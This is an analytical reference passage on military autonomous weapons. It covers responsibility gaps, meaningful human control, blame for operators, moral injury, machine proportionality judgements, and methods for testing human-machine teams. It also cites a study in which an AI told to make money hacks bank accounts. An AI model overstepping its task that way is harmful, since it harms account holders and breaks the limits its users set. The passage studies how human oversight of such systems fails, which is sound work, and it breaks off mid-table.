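Forces could use data they already collect to measure the value of waiting before firing. In exercises, they could let the software keep tracking each target for 30 seconds after it proposes to fire, then count how often the target's label changes and how often the new label is right. If one target in ten turns out to be a friendly aircraft or a family car, the wait is valuable. If the labels almost never improve, waiting is useful only when the person has other evidence to consult.

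## Keeping people morally responsible for the use of force

A captain can answer within the 40 seconds and still be wrong. Suppose the captain approves the shot, and the truck turns out to be one of the two the neighbouring unit captured. The shot kills its driver and a villager who had run ahead of the others. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of several things.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

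| Term | Question | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whose acts or omissions helped to bring the deaths about? | The captain, the engineers, whoever approved the summary's layout, and many others |
| Legal command responsibility | Who must answer, under law and service rules, for what the force did? | The captain, and perhaps officers above |
| Blameworthiness | Who did wrong, given what they knew and could do? | Unclear until somebody finds out what the captain could have known |
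| Moral authority | Who had the standing to make this decision and answer for it? | The captain, if the decision was really the captain's to make |

Tests for causal contribution and for wrongdoing can give different answers. For example, an engineer who wrote the recognition software helped cause the outcome, but did nothing wrong if the software met its specification and the engineer disclosed its weaknesses.

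The Cove bases command responsibility on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These articles require commanders to try to prevent and punish their subordinates' crimes, and commanders can be liable if they had reason to know of a crime and did nothing. The articles are hard to apply to the bridge case because a vehicle cannot commit a crime. A court would instead look at the captain's own order, and an honest, reasonable mistake about a target is not normally a war crime.

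Armed services can be stricter than courts. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain whose crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep. The navy removes her from command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. The captain at the bridge could similarly lose command without committing a crime.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes answerability, being the right person to explain a decision, from accountability, deserving praise or blame for it. The captain is certainly answerable for the shot, but whether the captain deserves blame depends on what the explanation reveals.

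### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. His argument runs as follows:

1. A force can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
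2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk. An autonomous machine can also make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled, much as grown children act independently of their parents.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
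5. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the opening premise on grounds of respect. He argues that if nobody answers for killing enemy soldiers, their killers are treating them like vermin. Another reason is practical, since courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute.

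Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for a stray artillery shell, and he treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 the same way. His argument applies only to a machine so independent that its commander is no longer responsible for what it does, yet unable to bear blame itself. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices without fully understanding their moral weight. The comparison also helps his critics, because international law punishes commanders who send young children to fight.

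Critics have attacked different premises of the argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that it rests on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. On this view, the machine is responsible for any genuine decisions it makes, and otherwise the decisions belong to the people behind it. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair answer, since children do seem to make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions the premise about punishment.

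Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* replies that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels, and can do the same for the actions of machines. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which it calls a "blank check". Grieving relatives would then have someone to question, and the complaint that it is unfair to hold that person responsible would be weaker because the person agreed to it. But a general who volunteers to take the blame has done nothing wrong by volunteering, so the arrangement makes the general answerable but not blameworthy.

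Filler denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. The law requires commanders to foresee the effects of their weapons reasonably well, so an officer who uses an unpredictable machine is at fault for using it. This argument is stronger for unreliable machines than for reliable ones. Suppose a vehicle wrongly kills a civilian in one attack per thousand, while human gunners do so in five. Choosing the vehicle is reasonable, and there may be no one to blame when it wrongly kills a civilian.

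Human gunners also make honest mistakes for which no one is to blame, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave their users unable to trace responsibility for the deaths the weapons cause. Whether a vehicle is such a weapon depends largely on how a force designs and uses it, so the responsibility gap is better seen as a risk to manage than as a fixed property of autonomy.

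The obvious way to keep people responsible is to require human approval. Sparrow expected this to work for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed people out of the decision. He also saw a weakness that applies to the bridge today. A fighter pilot may decide to fire based on icons that software has already labelled friend or foe, and if a label is wrong, it is still unclear who is responsible.

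### Two conditions for meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers the most developed account of what else control requires. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A person with a severe phobia may fail the second condition, because they may know the reasons to go outside and help someone yet be unable to act on them. The paper extends the decision process beyond one person's mind to include machines, screens and the other people involved.

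Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour should change accordingly. They illustrate a failure with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to rely on snow in the background, so it gave the wrong answer for a husky in snow.

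The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, an officer who can do nothing at the moment of firing may be responsible for a choice made hours earlier.

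Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so well-prepared limits, such as those in the advance control directives that Devitt proposes, could satisfy both. An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians is in control of the weapon and guilty of killing them.

The setting can also contribute to a failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that handle pedestrians badly. The captain could likewise send the villagers along a footpath away from the road, so that the software never has to tell them apart from attackers.

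The account does not specify whose reasons count most, how reliable the tracking must be, or how much a person must understand. Kozlovski adds that reasons sometimes do not settle what to do. One captain might risk losing the bridge to spare the villagers a small danger, while another might not, and both could be reasonable. A system that displays a single recommendation in such a case can hide that there was a choice to make.

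### Thirty proposals an hour

Suppose that the enemy attacks in earnest and the two ground vehicles send the captain 30 proposals to fire in an hour. At 30 seconds each, they take up 15 minutes. That looks manageable, but the proposals will not arrive at even intervals. In a 40-second window, the captain answers too late if a new proposal comes less than 22 seconds after the previous one. If they arrive at random, at an average of one every two minutes, the share that come too soon is

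$$1 - e^{-22/120} \approx 0.17$$

About five proposals an hour will therefore get a hurried answer or none, even if the captain does nothing else.

The tracking condition concerns whether the system's response would change if the facts did. If people were standing near the truck, the vehicle would still propose to fire because its camera is covered in dust. The captain could make up for this by checking another source, but a captain who approves by habit doesn't change the system's response. The system would fire whether or not villagers were on the road, so it fails to track the reason that matters most.

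The system can fail the tracing condition too, even though a person approves every shot. The engineers know that a blocked camera can produce "no civilians detected", but they assume the captain will check. The captain accepts responsibility for each shot, but believes the camera has a clear view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this pattern, in which some people understand the machine and others feel responsible for it, but no one does both. Telling the captain about the camera fault would fix the tracing problem, but tracking would improve only if the captain also had time to act on the warning.

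Having little to decide also seems to change how people feel about the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. There were six possible actions, and an AI system narrowed these to four, two or one for some groups and left all six for another. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject all those offered. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

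Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible to make up for it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt. The single-action group also made the best decisions, because the simulated AI always left the right action available until the final crash. Restricting people's options therefore improved safety only when it left them with one.

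Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of refusal a "pseudo-choice". Refusing to fire at the bridge is a more meaningful choice, but it starts to resemble one if earlier decisions have left the captain no other way to stop an attacker.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and the participants were not soldiers. Still, a captain who no longer feels that the decisions are theirs has less reason to examine the next one carefully.

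### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. In Elish's account, this protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filter that started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", and even the presidential commission, which criticised the whole organisation,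 wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer human-in-the-loop jobs, where, for example, a nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice. But experiments on blame have had mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility to a human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even though the tasks were identical.

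*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame. Studies of driving also disagree, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). The captain is probably more exposed to blame than the user who told the AI to make money, because that instruction was harmless and the captain approved a shot from a weapon.

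Investigators can resist the tendency, as the Tornado inquiry did by examining much more than the actions of the Patriot crew that fired. This matters for safety as well as fairness. If an inquiry at the bridge examines only the captain's actions, every other vehicle of the same type will still have the fault that caused a blocked camera to be reported as "no civilians detected".

Filler fears that commanders will escape blame by using machines as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. They may treat confidence scores and certificates as a "moral car wash" that makes a killing feel technically authorised. Staff who each handle one step, such as classifying or scoring a target, can likewise see themselves as mere technicians. Filler distinguishes delegation, in which a commander hands over a task but still answers for it, from abdication, in which the commander treats the machine's output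 as the decision. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) similarly warn that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can mask moral disengagement.

Elish's and Filler's warnings can both come true after the same shot. The captain says the software rated the truck hostile, the brigade says the captain pressed the button, and the procurement office says the software passed its tests. Filler expects senior leaders to plead ignorance in this way and push accountability down the ranks.

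Filler does not conclude that commanders should avoid AI. If a well-tested system would kill fewer civilians than a slower human process, a commander who refuses it to keep a clean conscience accepts avoidable deaths. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no study of how often commanders give up their judgement.

In the best-known alleged case, as The Cove recounts, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had relied heavily on Lavender, a system that listed possible targets in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some approvals. Israel's military disputed the report, calling its figures baseless and describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

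### Moral enmeshment and moral injury

Some soldiers may feel too much responsibility for a machine's actions. Moral injury is lasting harm people can suffer after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It often involves guilt, shame and loss of trust, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder centres on fear. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer soldiers would have to kill.

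Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that this may be wrong. He uses "moral enmeshment" for a bond in which people feel that a machine's acts are partly their own, and he gives three reasons to expect it. The philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool act as one unit, just as a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. Bomb-disposal soldiers have named their robots, mourned them and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. People also feel guilty about harm they cause by bad luck, as in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own.

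If Alexander is right, the captain could suffer moral injury even from a shot that nobody approved. Taking away the captain's power to decide might then make the injury worse, because the captain would have had no chance to prevent the death. An army that expects its machines to spare soldiers moral injury may also fail to prepare care for those who suffer it.

Alexander calls his argument a theoretical exploration, and the nearest evidence comes from the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between pilots of remotely piloted and crewed aircraft, while others found more symptoms among drone crews. Distance seems to protect people less than one might expect. But people decided to fire in those cases, so the studies cannot show how someone feels after a machine has made that decision.

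Faas and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt less responsible when the machine left them no choice. Both findings could be true, because the participants spent minutes with an imaginary drone, whereas a soldier may work with one machine for months and then see the bodies. A soldier might also feel detached at the time and guilty years later.

Alexander recommends involving chaplains and mental health specialists in developing these weapons and borrowing the US Air Force's methods of caring for drone crews. Whoever treats the captain also needs to distinguish feeling guilty from being at fault, because the captain may feel guilty without being blameworthy and an officer may feel nothing despite being seriously at fault.

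### Can a machine judge proportionality?

An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Annett and Giordano reserve this judgement for people, but add that no current or emerging algorithm can make it "yet", so their claim may not hold for later systems. They also want designers to build ethical codes and legal limits into machines, which could then apply moral limits, though a person would still have to weigh each case.

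Filler intends his objection to hold however much the technology improves. Software can estimate how much of a shrine a bomb would destroy, but he denies that any number can measure what the loss would mean to the people who worship there. A commander has to compare things that cannot be measured on the same scale and then live with the choice.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, disagrees. In 2014 he chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He says in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026, that advances in AI have changed his mind. He thinks humans in the loop already make weighted trade-offs between military effect, civilian harm, confidence and time. A machine could apply weights that commanders had set, and log them.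 If it got a decision wrong, the commander who set the weights would be accountable.

Suppose that stopping the truck is worth 8 points, and the software estimates that a shot would kill 0.3 civilians on average. If the captain has weighted one civilian life at 20 points, the expected harm is 6 points and the vehicle fires. If the weight is 30 points, the expected harm is 9 points and the vehicle holds fire. An inspector can read the captain's weight and challenge it, which is rarely possible with a decision that a frightened person made in three seconds.

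The example also supports Filler's view, because nobody could explain why a life is worth 20 points and not 30. But an officer who approves the shot without writing down a number still accepts some risk to civilians for some military gain. Omand's method makes visible a choice that human judgement can leave hidden, though the choice may still be wrong. The log is reliable only if the software follows the stated weights, which is harder to establish for a trained network than for a simple formula.

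Omand does not claim that machines are moral agents. He expects weighted systems to make fewer errors than people, but cites no trial. He also thinks the problem is easier at sea than in a crowded city. His remaining disagreement with Annett and Giordano's 2025 essay is over who makes the last judgement when time runs out. The essay requires human approval. Omand would let the machine decide within limits set by people, because a warship facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds.

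Whether software can judge proportionality depends on the case. It can probably do so for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water, where there is little to weigh. At the bridge, machine moral reasoning could be an added safeguard. The software would estimate the harm and veto any shot whose harm would exceed a fixed limit, and the captain would still have to approve any other shot.

### Speeding up the supervisor

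Another proposal is to keep the decision with people and try to make them faster with a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a machine and can also send information into the brain. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers its use by fighter pilots who supervise up to five armed drones. Current devices work best as surgical implants, because the skull weakens the signals that reach a sensor on the scalp.

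Supporters argue that such interfaces could close the responsibility gap by keeping a person in the loop at machine speed. A 2020 RAND study suggested they might become the only way for people to keep up. Enemark accepts that a pilot who could respond without moving a hand might cancel a mistaken attack in time to save civilians.

He opposes the idea for two reasons. First, a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to call in a drone strike, so the enemy could treat the prisoner as a continuing threat and either kill them or remove the device by force. The enemy might treat pilots without implants the same way, on suspicion. Second, pilots who receive the AI's output directly in the brain might stop experiencing it as separate from their own thoughts. Overriding the machine would then make no sense to them, and they would no longer be supervising it.

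The objection about prisoners is serious but may have a technical solution, such as an implant that stops working when the pilot ejects, provided the enemy believes it has stopped. The objection does not apply to devices worn on the scalp. The worry about merged thinking applies to both implants and scalp devices, but it is speculative because nobody has fielded such a system. Automation bias makes it plausible, since people already defer to advice they know comes from a machine.

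The time savings may also be small. Even if an interface eliminated the 8 seconds that the captain needs to notice an alert and send an answer, understanding and deciding would still take 24 seconds. Saving more would require the device to speed up the captain's thinking, which Enemark sees as the greatest risk to independent judgement. A clearer screen or fewer proposals would be safer to try first.

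### Testing whether the authority is real

A military can check whether its commanders have moral authority over the use of force or only press a button. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgement but doesn't list such checks. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that useful policy needs a careful classification of the ways people can control AI. The checks below suit the captain's role, which is to approve each shot.

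Time is the easiest to check. In an exercise, observers can measure how long officers need to reach a sound decision and compare this with the time the system allows. They should measure during a busy hour, when proposals overlap. The Cove describes an invented case in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. If the time allowed is too short, the commander can reduce the number of proposals, share the work or refuse.

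The captain also needs information that does not come from the recommendation. The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Another of its questions is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. A staff could collect officers' answers to that question over several exercises. If half the officers would ask whether the camera can see, the first screen should show whether it can.

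Filler sets a demanding standard for competence, under which commanders who cannot explain when a system is and is not reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Before the mission, an examiner could show the captain ten situations and ask what the vehicle would do in each. A captain who wrongly expects the vehicle to detect people behind dust is not ready to supervise it.

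A commander's freedom to refuse a machine's proposal depends on the rules and the culture as well as on the interface. The Cove ends its advice to commanders with the words "You can say no." That is hardly true if approval takes one tap while refusal requires a written reason and a call to brigade headquarters, or if officers who refuse lose their next promotion. The record of refusals can help show whether officers are free to refuse. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the chance that 30 in a row are all correct is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent, so a captain who approves all 30 has almost certainly approved a wrong one.

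The Cove also proposes that a second person approve the riskiest strikes. This helps only if that person has other evidence or different expertise. Otherwise, the second approval is not an independent check, because the same misleading summary could mislead both officers.

Finally, the record has to show who decided what, and what each person knew. Annett and Giordano's proposed archive would hold part of this, and Filler calls for logs that resist tampering. Filler also warns that being able to trace an output does not make anyone accountable, because somebody still has to read the record and act on it. For the shot at the bridge, a useful record might look like this:

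| When | Who | Decision | What they had in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Procurement office | Accepted software that reports "no civilians detected" from a blocked camera | A test report that listed the fault |
| June | Brigade staff | Approved a summary that leaves out people more than 150 metres from a target | A sample screen with no civilians on it |
| 12:20 | Captain | Kept the power to approve each shot | A read-back of the vehicles' limits |
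| 16:00:30 | Captain | Approved the shot | The summary, with no picture of the road and no mention of the captured trucks |

Many systems would save only the last row, without its final column. An investigator would then see a captain who approved a fatal shot after 30 seconds. With the whole table, the investigator can also question the people who made the March and June decisions and had months to think about them.

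## Measuring how well a human-machine team works

In the invented record of the shot at the bridge, a test report had listed the blocked-camera fault in March. Testing the software alone could not show what a captain would do when the fault occurred. Testers have to test people and machines together on the same work to learn that.

### Designing the test

An evaluation starts with a claim that the results could contradict. One such claim is that captains who use the software under jamming stop at least nine in ten harmful proposals in time and refuse no more than one in ten sound ones. "The software helps the captain" is too vague for results to contradict. Testers should set the pass marks before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose marks the system has already met.

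The tasks should include dull stretches as well as emergencies, since attention fades when little happens. The stress should be realistic too, with jammed links, overlapping alerts and tired officers. Much of the research lacks this realism. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, which found that most were done in laboratories. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) tests how much the setting matters. It scores performance by how long hackers controlled the rooms and how long a server stayed overheated, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion. An army could run most of its trials in a simulator and repeat a few outdoors to check whether captains behave differently there.

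The test needs three groups: people without the software, the software without people, and the two together. Suppose people alone judge 78 of 100 vehicles correctly, the software alone 84, and the team 81. Comparing the team only with people alone would show that the software helps, but not that the captains made its labels slightly less accurate. That would not justify removing the captains, because the team's 19 mistakes may be less deadly than the software's 16, but it would be a good reason to find out which correct labels they rejected.

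The people working without the software should have the same radios and cameras as those working with it, or the test will partly measure the effect of the equipment. Each officer should work both with and without the software, in random order, because officers get better at holding a bridge with practice.

A good machine makes too few mistakes to show whether its supervisor would catch them. If one label in 200 is wrong, a captain who judges 80 labels has a 67 per cent chance of never seeing an error. Testers therefore have to plant errors, which should copy mistakes the software really makes, such as calling a captured truck hostile in dust. Frequent planted errors keep captains suspicious, so they will probably catch a larger share of these than of the rarer real ones. To estimate the difference, testers can give some captains several error-free hours first and plant a single error at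 the end.

A software update can make the results out of date. The new version may fail at something an older one could do, as one of the language models in Nichols's examples did, and the captain will still expect the old behaviour. After each update, testers should rerun the earlier cases, including those the system passed, with captains who learned on the previous version.

### Freezing the scene to measure awareness

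The best-supported test of situational awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze the simulation without warning and ask the operator questions about the situation, which the operator answers from memory. At the bridge, they might ask where the people on foot are (perception), whether any camera can see the road (comprehension) and who will reach the truck within three minutes (projection). They compare the answers with those of experts who know the full scenario, and score each level separately.

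Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 earlier reviews of situation awareness measures. Across 152 studies, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) detected theoretically predicted differences in awareness 85.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that froze the scenario, scored the levels of awareness or the questions separately, and had enough participants. They advise waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, then freezing at random intervals of three to six minutes, for no more than two minutes each time. Operators also need three to five practice runs.

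These figures deserve some caution because the supporting evidence comes from very few reviews. The main reviews are on the publication list of SA Technologies, Endsley's company, so Endsley has been both the technique's inventor and its chief assessor. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores. One review looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in only two.

The questions can also change what they measure. A captain asked whether drone 5's camera is clear may start checking it. A freeze also gives the captain up to two minutes to think, so testers should not freeze the scene during a 40-second window they want to time.

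The Situation Present Assessment Method asks operators questions without freezing the task. But it detected only 64 per cent of expected differences, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or added workload. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier still, but the ratings seem to reflect confidence more than awareness. People who have just succeeded may also rate their awareness too highly.

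Situation awareness needs to be measured directly because people can perform well without it. For example, a captain may hold fire out of habit without knowing that families are present. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Measuring a whole headquarters is harder. In an older review, *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon concluded that no valid and reliable measure yet existed for military command and control. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a workable compromise from a training exercise. Twice a day the exercise stopped and a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's computer, but the times were fixed, so staff could learn to expect the interruptions.

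In SAGAT, testers question only the people, but much of the team's information is in its machines. At each freeze, testers could also record whether any machine had a given fact, whether the captain's screen displayed it and whether the captain knew it. At four o'clock, drone 4's last report mentions the families, but the summary leaves them out and the captain does not know about them, so the fault is in the summary and training the captain would not fix it.

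### Workload on a scale of 0 to 100

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate six items from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the original method they also compare the items in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one in each pair that mattered more. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it. Here is how a captain might score an afternoon at the bridge:

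| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,100 |

The weighted score is $1{,}100/15 \approx 73$, while the plain average is $330/6 = 55$, so scores from two tests are comparable only if both use the same method. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes the plain average as the recommended method because the weights add little.

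The performance scale runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. A captain who did well should mark about 10, but one who misreads the scale and marks 90 raises the plain average by 13 points. In *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

The total is hard to interpret even when people fill in the form correctly. A score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60, because the relationship between workload and ratings is not linear. Babaei and colleagues cite two groups who only had to wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. A single number also hides peaks. A captain who was idle for 55 minutes and overwhelmed for five may report a moderate workload, though the five minutes matter most. The questionnaire is therefore better for comparing two displays on the same task than for setting a maximum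 workload.

### Scoring reliance

Testers measure reliance by counting how often captains accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Testers should report both rates, because a captain who accepts all advice gets a perfect score on the first.

Campagner (2026) gives formulas for tests in which people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. Suppose that a captain judges 100 vehicles this way, and changes an answer only when the software's label contradicts it:

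| | Captain's first answer right | Captain's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 56 | 24, of which the captain corrects 18 |
| Label wrong | 10, of which the captain keeps 6 | 10 |

The score for taking good advice is $18/24$, or 75 per cent, and the score for resisting bad advice is $6/10$, or 60 per cent. The formulas leave out the ten wrong labels that matched the captain's own mistakes. With those included, the captain rejected only six of 20 wrong labels, or 30 per cent. This is a better guide to how many wrong labels will get through than the 60 per cent, which measures how firmly the captain holds a correct opinion.

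Neither figure explains why captains accept wrong labels. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows advice from how well the person can tell when it is right or wrong. Testers could apply this distinction by showing the captain's screen to an expert with unlimited time. If the expert also accepts the wrong label, the screen lacks the necessary evidence and the captain had little chance of doing better.

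### Conversation, movement and heart rate

Testers can study teamwork by recording who passes information to whom, as the study of mission command staff did when it mapped information sharing as a network. An experienced team may need few messages, so following one important fact is more useful than counting links. For example, testers could measure how long the sighting of the families takes to reach the captain, and count the runs in which it never does. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, goes beyond counting messages with a method for monitoring common ground, which he applied to the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

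Questionnaires get in the way on a real mission. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes measuring trust through behaviour instead, such as how quickly people react and how often they intervene. It also reports that changes in trust were correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Such signals are ambiguous, though, because a captain who rarely intervenes may have good reason to trust the machine or may have stopped watching it.

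Testers can record physiological measures continuously without interrupting anyone. Rauffet combined these measures with behavioural data to estimate operators' mental workload. Eye tracking can show that the captain looked at the dust warning, but not that the captain understood it. Heart rate also responds to stress, so a captain's heart rate will be high under fire regardless of what the software does. Testers can use these signals to find moments to ask about afterwards.

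### Measures of command authority

None of these instruments measures whether a commander can change and stop what a force does. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) comes closest. It counted how often three experts working with AI agents in a simulated emergency overrode the AI's allocation of tasks. Three people are far too few for a general conclusion, and the count is hard to interpret because frequent overrides might mean either that the commander was firmly in charge or that the machine kept making bad choices.

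The three measures below are this reference's own proposals, and nobody has tested them.

**Harmful actions stopped in time.** Testers plant harmful actions and calculate the share that the commander stops before it is too late. Suppose a captain stops 14 of 20 in time (70 per cent), overlooks one, misjudges two and stops three too late because the link delayed the order. A perfect link would raise the score to 85 per cent, more than better training in judgement could.

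If testers measure only the share of unsound actions a captain stops, a captain who stops every action scores 100 per cent, so they also have to report how many sound actions the captain stopped. If the vehicles hold fire by default, a captain who does nothing also scores 100 per cent, so only deliberate refusals should count.

**Fidelity to changed intent** is how well the machines follow a new order when the commander changes the original during a run. Testers should score only the moments when the old and new orders require different actions. Suppose the captain tells the drones to prioritise the village over the road. Over the next hour, there are 25 moments when this should change what a drone does, and the drones follow the new order in 22 of them, or 88 per cent. Testers should also record how long the change took and whether it altered anything the captain wanted to keep.

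One measure is the share of a commander's options that are still open when the software asks for approval. Before the test run, experienced officers list what a commander might reasonably do about, for example, a suspicious truck: fire, hold fire, block the road, warn the driver or send another drone. If only firing and holding fire are still possible when the software asks, the score is two out of five. The score depends on the list, so testers should use the same one for every system they compare.

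### Can anyone measure moral authority?

Moral authority is a normative status, so no instrument can detect it the way SAGAT detects that an operator is unaware of a fact. A survey can measure whether captains feel responsible or whether observers consider them responsible, but both groups can be wrong.

Testers can check the five preconditions set out earlier, which include time to decide and a complete record, but they should not average the results, because the lowest score is more informative. A captain who fully meets four of the conditions but has no power to refuse would average 80 per cent, yet have no real authority over the shot.

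A further test, again this reference's own proposal, would measure whether decisions respond to moral reasons. Testers run the same scenario twice, hours apart, with one difference, such as whether families are walking behind the truck. If the captain approves the shot both times, the families made no difference to the decision. Repeating this with several captains would show how often the team fails the tracking condition. But the testers decide which reasons should matter, and a captain can respond to all of them and still decide badly. Passing these tests doesn't establish that a team has moral authority, although a team that fails them probably lacks it.

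### Pfaff's alternative to reliability

Most of these measures require knowing the right answer, which may be impossible for a plan or a forecast when the commander has to act. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, therefore proposes judging "cognitive fit", which is how well the people, software and data together suit the environment in which they operate.

The usual approach uses four kinds of evidence, which are technical checks of the model, its robustness in varied conditions, its record of success and failure, and expert opinion. Pfaff accepts this approach for labeling vehicles but not for plans and forecasts. For these, he argues, a good record in familiar situations gives little assurance about a new one. An output can also be true but useless, such as an accurate forecast that arrives after the convoy has crossed.

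Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. The truck's type is a puzzle. The enemy commander's plan for dusk is closer to a mystery, so the staff has to reason from clues to the most plausible explanation. Pfaff gives the example of vehicles that are unusually far apart. The best available explanation may be that they are trying to hide, since spacing makes vehicles harder to detect, but it could still be wrong.

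Pfaff's argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. Nobody can verify a single forecast in advance, but testers can score a series afterwards. If $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If software gives many events a 70 per cent chance and seven in ten of them happen, it scores

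$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

This is slightly better than guessing. The method needs many comparable events, which wars may not provide. Forecasts are also harder to assess when commanders act on them. If the captain blocks the road because the software predicts an attack, and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the roadblock may have worked.

### Can fit be scored?

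Pfaff proposes 13 measures in three groups. The last two columns give our view of how easy they would be to score at the bridge.

| Kind of fit | What Pfaff would assess | Fairly easy to score | Hard to score |
|---|---|---|---|
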